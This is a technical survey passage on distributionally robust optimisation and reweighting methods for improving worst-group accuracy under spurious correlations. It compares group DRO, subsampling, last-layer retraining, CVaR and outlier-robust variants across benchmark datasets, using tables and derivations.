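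Three models illustrate the two-point counterexample for non-convex losses. Suppose the first has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and a compromise has a loss of 0.6 on both. DRO chooses the compromise. Under any fixed weighting, at least one point carries half the weight or more, and the model with zero loss on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so the compromise is never selected. This can't happen with a convex loss, because averaging the parameters of the first two models would give a model with a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

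### Balanced data compared with group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues used four datasets to test how well simple balancing works on real networks, a question the existence proof leaves open. Group reweighting draws training examples from every group with equal probability. Group subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Class reweighting and class subsampling balance class labels in the same ways and ignore the attribute.

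Each method got 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset, and the researchers ran every combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with attribute labels, without which every method did much worse. These are the mean worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
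|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO improves on average-loss training by a mean of 7.0 points, and group subsampling improves on it by 5.3. The 1.7-point gap between them comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and a significance test showed no significant difference among the three methods that use group labels.

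Tuning also changes how large the benefit of group DRO appears. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat average-loss training by 27.7 points (91.4% against 63.7%) in the search by Sagawa and colleagues, but by only 1.6 points (87.1% against 85.5%) in the search by Idrissi and colleagues. Most of the change is in the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and their best runs of average-loss training on Waterbirds used batches of four images instead of 128. A large reported gain for group DRO can therefore reflect a weak baseline.

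Unlike the other datasets, MultiNLI has a rare spurious feature. Negation words appear in only 7% of the sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for such a mild correlation. Subsampling completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, but it discards about 96% of the training pairs. Group DRO keeps all the data and can stop giving a group extra weight once its loss falls.

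Group subsampling depends less on regularisation than group DRO and group reweighting do, an advantage the table doesn't show. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, with no early stopping and the smallest penalty, the mean fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for group reweighting and 1.5 for group subsampling. That left subsampling about seven points ahead of group DRO.

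Subsampling also often takes less compute than group DRO. If an epoch is one pass through the data a method uses, the best subsampling setting on CelebA had processed about 45,000 images by its best epoch, compared with about 2.5 million for the best group DRO setting. On Waterbirds there was no saving, because subsampling needed about 175 passes through its 224 images, while group DRO needed six through the full set.

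Early stopping makes reweighting behave more like subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that a short run with equal draws from each group misses many of the majority examples. On CelebA, if such a run made as many draws as there are training images, it would use each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but only about 44% of the images of people who aren't blond.

### Why weights lose their effect in large models

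In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied overparameterisation, which means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training data. They varied model size and used inverse-size weights throughout. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images had errors above 60%. Average error fell as the networks grew. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where they used logistic regression on random combinations of image features. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 of these combinations, and was at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training image.

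The shape of the loss explains much of this. The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the model's score in favour of the correct label. For large scores this is almost exactly $e^{-s}$, and a weight $q$ turns it into

$$q\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s - \ln q)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by $q$ is like subtracting $\ln q$ from its score. To make the waterbirds on land count as much as the landbirds on land, each one needs about 62 times the weight, which is like subtracting 4.1 from its score. If typical scores are around 5, training has to raise the waterbirds' scores considerably to compensate. But once a model classifies every training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further by scaling up all the scores, and when they reach 100 a subtraction of 4.1 hardly matters. In the limit, a linear model tends towards the max-margin classifier, which depends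 on the examples nearest the boundary and not on their weights.

Subsampling does affect the max-margin classifier, because it removes examples. Sagawa and colleagues link its success to their argument that training favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the full Waterbirds training set, that feature is the background. In a balanced subset of 224 images, however, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 112 of them, while one that relies on the bird, with the same 10% error rate as before, has to memorise only about 22.

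They proved a version of this for linear models with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise individual examples. The squared size of the parameters measures how much the model memorises. It only needs to grow with the number of minority examples if the model relies on the spurious feature, but it grows with the total number of examples if the model relies on a noisy core feature. When minority examples make up at most 1 in 2,001 and the spurious feature is precise enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise features, weighted logistic regression can keep worst-group error below a quarter, even when minority examples make up 1 in 2,001.

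On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on the full data with reweighting. The two networks had almost the same average error.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't involve memorisation. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values. For example, two classes might have a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around −4 and 4, with 10,000 examples drawn from the lower class and 100 from the upper one. The examples closest to the other class will typically lie near −0.3 and 1.7. The max-margin boundary is halfway between them, at 0.7, but the boundary that minimises the higher of the two classes' error rates is at 0. Cutting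 the larger class to 100 examples restores the symmetry and moves the max-margin boundary back to about 0.

If the feature were uniformly distributed, both samples would reach almost to the edge of their range, and discarding data would make no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved corresponding results for classes of equal size that contain groups of unequal size, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it.

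### Weights that change during training

Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so results about fixed weights do not automatically apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended those results to any method that gives each example a weight at each training step, including group DRO.

The argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Take two training examples with three features each, $x_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ with target −1, and start with all parameters at zero. Under squared loss, every gradient step adds a multiple of $x_1$ and a multiple of $x_2$ to the parameters, so they always have the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both targets, but only $x_1 - x_2 = (1, -1, 0)$ has this form. The example weights change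 the size of the steps and therefore the path, but if the training error goes to zero, the end point is the same as for average-loss training.

Zhai and colleagues trained linear models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using average-loss training, inverse-size weights and group DRO. All three methods converged to the same model. They also proved that, for regression with neural networks, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ordinary one shrinks towards zero as the networks get wider.

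Regularisation breaks the equivalence only if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data. For the same wide networks, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the regularised network's training error still falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unregularised average-loss network by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different solutions but kept the training loss above zero. This agrees with the earlier results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the penalties that made group DRO effective were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength.

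These theorems apply only to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models and are trained indefinitely, and most of the results also require each example's weight to settle at a positive value. Real training runs may stop far from this limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the last layer of a trained network had not reached the max-margin classifier even after ten times the usual number of steps. The theory therefore explains why the effect of weights fades with long training, but it doesn't rule out useful gains before then. Zhai (2025) still concludes in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

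Changing the loss can also keep the weights relevant. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss that falls as a power of the score, $1/s^{\alpha}$, instead of exponentially. A weight $q$ then has the same effect as dividing the score by $q^{1/\alpha}$. Unlike a fixed offset of 4.1, that factor matters just as much when all the scores grow, and for linear classifiers the final model does depend on the weights.

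### Retraining only the last layer

The tests on grey backgrounds suggested that networks trained on average loss have often learned the core feature already, so retraining the whole network may be unnecessary. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network on average loss, discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed. They then fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.

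This balanced set is small compared with the number of features the network produces. The method therefore penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and averages the results over ten random balanced subsets. It needs group labels for the held-out data but not for the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, and its group DRO figures come from earlier work.

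| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| New last layer on balanced data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

A new linear layer can only use information about the bird that the rest of the network already provides, so the rise from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds comes from using existing features differently. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work that found features from average-loss training to be highly competitive with those from group DRO on several datasets.

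Retraining only the last layer has limits when the network's features are weighted more heavily towards the spurious cue. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

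Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained the network with average loss on one part of the training data, then fitted the last layer with group DRO on the other part. The second part has to be separate because the network has already memorised the images it was trained on, so its group losses on those images no longer show where it will fail. A single layer also has much less capacity to memorise, which partly substitutes for the strong penalty. On Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues used 30% of the training data to fit the last layer. They report that the method generally compares well with group DRO on the whole network.

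For a time it was unclear whether the gain came from the balanced data or from the retraining itself, since some researchers had seen improvements even with unbalanced held-out data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that networks squeeze the features of each class together on the training images but not on new ones, so a layer fitted to new images would find a better boundary. They found little sign of this during normal training.

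They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage of training and for the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. The comparison model, trained on average loss, also got the held-out data. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

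MultiNLI was again an exception, because accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more examples from the majority groups. That would also help explain why equal weights and subsampling did much worse than group DRO on this dataset.

If equal groups aren't always best, the weights can be learned. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, do this with a small set of examples that have group labels and a larger set that doesn't. They fit the last layer to the larger set and adjust the weight of each example in it to lower the worst-group loss on the labelled set. To find out which way to adjust a weight, they estimate how the loss on a labelled group would change if example $i$ counted slightly more:

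$$-\nabla L_g(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss on the labelled examples of group $g$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that giving the example more weight would lower the group's loss. The method combines the values for different groups using multiplicative group weights like those in group DRO.

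Restricting the reweighting to the last layer and penalising that layer's parameters makes the training loss strictly convex. The last layer therefore has a unique solution for each set of example weights, and the formula for the effect of a small change in those weights is exact. The penalty also keeps the example weights from losing their effect. Qiao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy 1.0 percentage point higher on average than the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

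## Worst-case training without group labels

The methods that raised worst-group accuracy most reliably all used attribute labels, if only on a small held-out set, but often nobody has recorded such labels. Lenders in the United States, for example, may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020). Without labels, DRO usually defines its uncertainty set as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. It then minimises the loss on the worst distribution in that set, and the choice of distance measure determines which shifts the set includes.

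### Three kinds of distance

An f-divergence compares how common each example is under two distributions. Let $r(z)$ be the frequency of example $z$ under the new distribution $Q$ divided by its frequency under the training distribution $P$. The uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \big\{Q : \mathbb{E}_P[f(r(z))] \le \delta\big\},$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(r) = r \log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson or chi-squared divergence. The adversary may make some training examples more common and others rarer, but can't alter an example or add a new one. The radius $\delta$ limits how uneven the weights become.

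Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Here the adversary may give no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight, so the worst choice is to put all the weight on the examples with the highest losses. With losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \sum_i w_i = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \ell_i = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)\Big\}.$$

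The second form is convenient for training. The number $\eta$ acts as a threshold, and only examples with losses above it affect the model.

CVaR is appealing because no group's mean loss can exceed it if every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. This holds because the adversary could have chosen any one of the groups. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and a similar result for the chi-squared set. A user could cover the waterbirds on land by setting $\alpha$ to about 1.2%, without knowing which images show them. However, the guarantee is useful only if training can make the CVaR low.

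A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary change the examples themselves. It needs a cost $c(z, z')$ for turning example $z$ into $z'$, and the distance between two distributions is the lowest mean cost of turning one into the other:

$$W_c(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}\big[c(z, z')\big].$$

Each $\pi$ is a plan for moving the examples of $P$ so that they end up distributed as $Q$. With a budget of $\delta$, the adversary may alter every photograph slightly or a few photographs heavily. The worst-case loss has an equivalent form that treats the examples separately:

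$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z') - \lambda\, c(z, z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of change, and the adversary alters each example to maximise the example's loss minus the total penalty.

The cost function therefore decides which changes count as small. If it measures the difference between pixels, replacing the forest behind a bird with a lake is a large change, while a faint change to every pixel is a small one. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi instead assign zero cost to changing a sensitive attribute such as gender, along with its effects on features such as education and income. The ball then contains the same person with a different gender. But this requires naming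 the attribute and supplying or estimating the causal model, much as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen need extra information to measure distance only along style features.

With a plain distance, a larger ball can even favour the spurious feature. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss (1 minus the score for the correct label, or zero if that is negative), the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\delta$ times the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example, the core feature has values of ±1 and the spurious feature has values of ±5. Suppose the core feature always agrees with the label and the spurious feature agrees 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the core feature, with a weight of 1, has a training loss of 0 and a worst-case loss of $\delta$. One that uses only the spurious feature, with a weight of 0.2, has a loss of 2 on 5% of examples, so its worst-case loss is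 $0.1 + 0.2\delta$. Once $\delta$ exceeds 0.125, the second classifier has the lower worst-case loss, because the adversary has to move an example five times as far to flip the spurious feature.

### Minority examples and wrong labels

Divergence balls and CVaR have a different weakness because they put more weight on high-loss examples, whatever the cause of the loss. For example, on 1,000 training examples, a model that relies on a spurious feature might have a loss of 0.1 on 900 ordinary examples, 2 on 50 minority examples where the feature points to the wrong class, and 4 on 50 examples with wrong labels. The table shows how each objective divides its weight.

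| Objective | 900 ordinary | 50 minority | 50 mislabelled | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| CVaR, $\alpha$ = 10% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.00 |
| CVaR, $\alpha$ = 5% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, $\delta$ = 1.46 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 2.87 |

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the minority's share of the data, CVaR depends only on the mislabelled examples. Reducing the minority's loss from 2 to 0 would leave CVaR at 4, so training pushes the model to fit the wrong labels instead. Doubling $\alpha$ would include the minority, but only because there happen to be 50 wrong labels, a number the user wouldn't know. In the Kullback–Leibler ball, the weights grow exponentially with the loss, and a mislabelled example gets 7.4 times the weight of a minority one.

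Group labels change the outcome. If the minority is one group and the remaining 950 examples are the other, the group losses are 2 and 0.31, so group DRO gives all its weight to the minority. This requires the mislabelled examples to be in the large group. They can end up in the small group when the class label helps define the groups, as in the Waterbirds example.

### The theorem of Hu and colleagues

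Removing every wrong label would not be enough for classification, because the adversary can still only move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. By the result of Hu and colleagues, the worst-case error then rises with the ordinary error rate $e$ and depends on nothing else about the classifier. For the Pearson divergence the relationship has a simple form, up to the point where it reaches 100%:

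$$\text{worst-case error} = e + \sqrt{\delta\, e\,(1 - e)}.$$

For Waterbirds with $\delta = 0.5$, the background rule, which makes 5% errors, has a worst-case error of 20%, while the bird rule, which makes 10% errors, has a worst-case error of 31%.

The theorem assumes the 0–1 loss (1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and an adversary who can weight every example separately. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof for CVaR, where the worst-case error is $e/\alpha$ or 100%, whichever is lower. When classifiers tie at 100%, the one with the lowest ordinary error is still among the best. If $\alpha$ is 1.2%, small enough to cover the waterbirds on land, both rules score 100%, so the objective can't be used to choose between them.

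Classifiers must also be deterministic. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every input. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha$ = 10%. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction reduces the CVaR to 0.2 without changing the average accuracy. The random choice spreads the errors over more examples, whether or not a spurious feature caused them.

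Training uses smooth losses, which distinguish between errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But Hu and colleagues also showed that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, DRO over a divergence ball has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. This does harm when a model has to trade one kind of error against another, as it does with the two rules. It would be harmless if the bird always identified the class, because the best classifier could just use the bird.

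The theorem doesn't apply when examples are weighted by group, because the adversary can't give more weight to a misclassified waterbird on land without also giving more to the correctly classified ones. The worst case therefore depends on which birds a rule misclassifies, and the bird rule does better in that case.

Hu and colleagues used linear classifiers on four datasets to compare weighting examples separately with tying weights within groups. They merged the original classes into broader ones, used the original classes as groups, and measured error under the worst reweighting of the groups within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. Weighting examples separately gave higher worst-case and ordinary error than average-loss training on all four datasets. On satellite images, for instance, the worst-case error was 62.1% with average-loss training, 66.2% with separate weights and 50.5% with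 tied weights. However, ordinary error on these images rose from 36.4% with average-loss training to 40.7% with tied weights.

### Averaging losses over similar inputs

One way to restrict the adversary without naming groups is to assume that only the inputs shift. Duchi and colleagues let the distribution of inputs $X$ change but keep the distribution of the label $Y$ given the input fixed. The adversary can still choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, but has to choose it by input alone. The worst-case loss becomes the CVaR of the expected loss at each input:

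$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \eta,\ 0\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

A wrong label that occurs by chance now matters less, because the inner expectation averages over all the labels that the input might receive.

Most datasets contain only one label for each input, so this expectation is hard to estimate. If several annotators can label each input, their labels give a direct estimate. These are repeated labels for one unchanged input, not repeated observations of an object. When each input has only one label, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and their method in effect smooths losses across neighbours. In the example of 1,000, a mislabelled example with nine ordinary neighbours would have a smoothed loss of 0.49. Minority examples close to one another would keep a loss of 2 and become the worst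 case.

Duchi and colleagues simulated a regression problem in which 15% of the data follow the opposite slope from the rest and the majority's outcomes are noisy. Average-loss training follows the majority. CVaR on individual losses mostly selects noisy points from the majority, so it overstates the worst-case loss. The smoothed version was trained to protect any 30% of the population, and its loss stayed within 1.2 times the ideal model's for every size of worst-off subpopulation tested. With 50 input features, it beat both alternatives on the worst 5% once it had more than about 1,000 examples. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. At best, the error bound for 50 features shrinks as $n^{-1/51}$, though Duchi and colleagues think this is too pessimistic.

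For images, most of the protection comes from the smoothness assumption. If every input is distinct and its label is certain, the expected loss at an input equals the loss on its one example, so limiting the shift to inputs changes nothing. The method then depends on a distance measure that places waterbirds on land near one another and mislabelled images among ordinary ones.

The assumption of a fixed label distribution can also fail. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. Smokers tend to be thinner but have more heart disease, so the relationship between obesity and heart disease changes in a clinic full of smokers. The relationship would stay fixed if the data recorded smoking. To identify variables that might be missing, they show annotators training examples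 with their labels and ask them to describe in their own words what else could explain each label. The method turns these descriptions into vectors and smooths losses over examples that are similar in both input and description. The final model uses only the original input.

In one experiment, the training set had 4,000 handwritten digits, of which about 10% were upside down and 10% partly covered. All the test digits were upside down. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression.

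| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 43% |
| DRO without annotations (two versions) | 41–43% |
| DRO with annotators' descriptions | 48% |
| DRO with the true transformation | 52% |
| DRO with descriptions shuffled between images | 42% |

The shuffled control shows that the gain came from the content of the descriptions. The annotators did not know which transformations to expect, but rotation is easy to see once the label is known.

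The second, harder test was to predict which police stops in New York led to an arrest, with 80% of the training stops from Manhattan and all the test stops from Brooklyn. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, less than half of the gain from using the true location. It is also unclear how much the annotators added. Srivastava and colleagues found that the annotators' words raised the accuracy of predicting location from 61.3% to 64.8%. But the annotators had seen whether each stop led to an arrest, and adding that outcome instead of their words raised it to 65.9%.

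### Limiting which examples gain weight

Another approach assumes that real groups have short descriptions. "Waterbirds on land" takes a label and one visual feature, whereas picking out 50 randomly mislabelled examples from 1,000 takes about 280 bits. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses this difference to restrict the adversary. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), the adversary is a small network or a single linear layer that receives the label $y_i$ and the main model's internal features $h_i$, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to maximise

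$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(h_i, y_i)\,(\ell_i - \eta)\ -\ \beta \cdot \text{complexity}(w),$$

while the main model minimises the weighted loss. The penalty $\beta$ discourages complicated weighting rules, so a mislabelled example gains weight only if it resembles other examples with high losses.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies from that paper in per cent. The restricted adversary is the small network.

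| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Class reweighting | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| Restricted adversary | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

Restricting the adversary closes at least two thirds of the gap between CVaR and group DRO, but class reweighting does almost as well, so these results are weak evidence for the restriction. Tests on Waterbirds and CelebA with random label errors are stronger evidence, because the restricted adversary clearly outperformed both CVaR and a method that infers which examples are in the minority from an earlier model's errors. Its most heavily weighted examples also included a larger share of true minority examples than CVaR's did, and this advantage shrank as the penalty became weaker.

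The method helps little when the shift does not follow simple groups. On satellite images from later years than the training data, the better of its two versions reached 32.3% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 32.4% for average-loss training.

A blunter remedy is *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), which drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. In the example of 1,000, setting $\epsilon$ to 5% removes exactly the 50 mislabelled examples, and CVaR then concentrates on the minority. Setting it to 10% removes the minority too. The method assumes that outliers have higher losses than minority examples. If minority examples have the higher losses, it discards them first.

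Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers caused DRO's poor performance. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DRO was less accurate than average-loss training and fluctuated from one epoch to the next. They repeatedly trained a model on average loss and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. DRO then became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO inaccurate and unstable again but barely affected average-loss training. The label flipping is clearer evidence that outliers were the cause, because the removed examples may have included difficult but correct ones.

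They then compared worst-group accuracy on larger datasets, each with 16 groups. On CelebA it was 53.9% with average-loss training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% when CVaR also discarded outliers. On CivilComments the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, though the confidence intervals for the two CVaR versions overlap. Without discarding outliers, CVaR lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 12 points.

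In these experiments, Zhai and colleagues still used group labels on validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. None of the rules they tried for making these choices without group labels worked well. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was about 0.25, but the smallest group makes up 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee that motivates CVaR didn't cover that group.

The theory for discarding outliers is also weak for small groups. One bound on the highest group loss is never lower than $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}\,/\,\alpha$, where $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square loss, $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data, and $\epsilon$ is the noise level. For $\alpha$ = 0.8% and $\epsilon$ = 0.5%, the noise level that Zhai and colleagues suspect in CelebA, this is about $27\sigma$. The mean loss of a group that size can't exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about $11\sigma$,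 under any model, so the bound is uninformative here. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights training examples using a small validation set with correct class and group labels, rather than using the loss to find minority examples. This reference set is itself weighted towards the minority groups. Within each class, the method finds the way to transport the training examples onto the reference set with the smallest total distance, measured between features from a pretrained network. If giving a training example more weight would increase that total, the method reduces its weight. A landbird mislabelled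 as a waterbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it loses weight however high its loss is. Jo and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, even when the label errors are concentrated in minority groups. The gain depends on the validation set's group labels, which determine the examples the method favours.

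## Which groups must be labelled, and what happens when labels are missing

Group DRO assumes that someone has identified the spurious attribute, that every training example has a label for it, and that the training data contain every combination of attribute and class. Real datasets often violate at least one of these assumptions. The spurious attribute may be unknown, its labels may be wrong or cover only a small sample of the examples, or a combination may be missing from the data.

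### Combinations with few or no examples

If every training image in Waterbirds matched the bird to its background, two of the four groups would be empty. An empty group has no average loss, so group DRO would minimise the higher of the average losses on the other two, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The background rule makes no errors in either group, while the bird rule misclassifies 10% of the images in each, so group DRO would select the background rule. Reweighting can't change this, because every mixture of the two groups contains only matching images. The missing combinations must come from other data, such as a small held-out set used to retrain the last layer.

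Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, explain why a rare combination differs so much from an absent one. They compare the training distribution with an ideal one in which every combination of class and spurious attribute is equally common. For each, they consider the most compact representation of the input that keeps all the information about the label. Suppose the relation between input and label is the same in both distributions. If the training distribution contains every possible input, even in the wrong proportions, its most compact representation is also the right one for the ideal distribution. If some inputs are missing, the representation may contain a spurious feature or lack a core one. For example, when every cow stands on grass, "cow" and "grass" carry the same information, so the data give no reason to prefer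 the animal to the ground as a feature.

That result is about distributions, so it in effect assumes unlimited data. With 56 waterbirds on land, a network can still memorise the exceptions. In the convergence theory for group DRO, the number of examples each group needs for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so adding a two-valued attribute to the group definition doubles the number of groups and the total number of examples. We can't tell from that rate whether 56 images are enough for a particular network. Small groups also make success hard to measure, since an accuracy of 90% on 56 test images has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

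### Labels for the wrong attribute

A dataset can have plenty of examples and complete labels, but the labels may record an attribute that isn't causing the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires were more common in the images of one sex, and that the model used them to predict disease. Once the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

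Alloula and colleagues built four datasets, each with a class, a spurious attribute, and a second attribute that doesn't itself predict the class.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Second attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
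| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In training, the spurious attribute matched the class in 95% of examples for one value of the second attribute and in 80% for the other. In the test data, it was unrelated to the class. A model that relies on the spurious attribute will therefore show an accuracy gap on the second attribute in any data that resemble the training set. On the unbiased X-ray test data, a model trained on average loss had a gap of 22.0 points between patients with and without a pacemaker, and 5.2 points between the sexes. On the validation data, the gaps were 5.8 points by pacemaker and 11.6 points by sex, which made sex look like the bigger problem.

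The researchers trained 306 models with four methods, using up to 15 definitions of the groups for each method. Two of the methods, group DRO and resampling the groups to equal size, reweight the training data. The other two change the model. One gives each group its own output layer, and the other makes the internal features of different groups more alike. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

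Training with the right groups raised AUC by more than 0.07 compared with average-loss training. Using the wrong groups lowered it by up to 0.08 for group DRO and resampling, and by 0.14 in one case for the method that aligns features. Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by the second attribute, which had the visible gap, lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. Their counts do not cover the other two.

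Group DRO and resampling worked when the groups combined the class with the spurious attribute. Grouping by the spurious attribute alone didn't help, because reweighting those groups leaves the correlation intact. In the training data, 87.5% of patients with a pacemaker have the disease, and changing the total weight of those patients doesn't alter that share. But two groups were enough if one contained the examples that follow the correlation and the other contained those that break it.

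### How close reweighting can get to unbiased data

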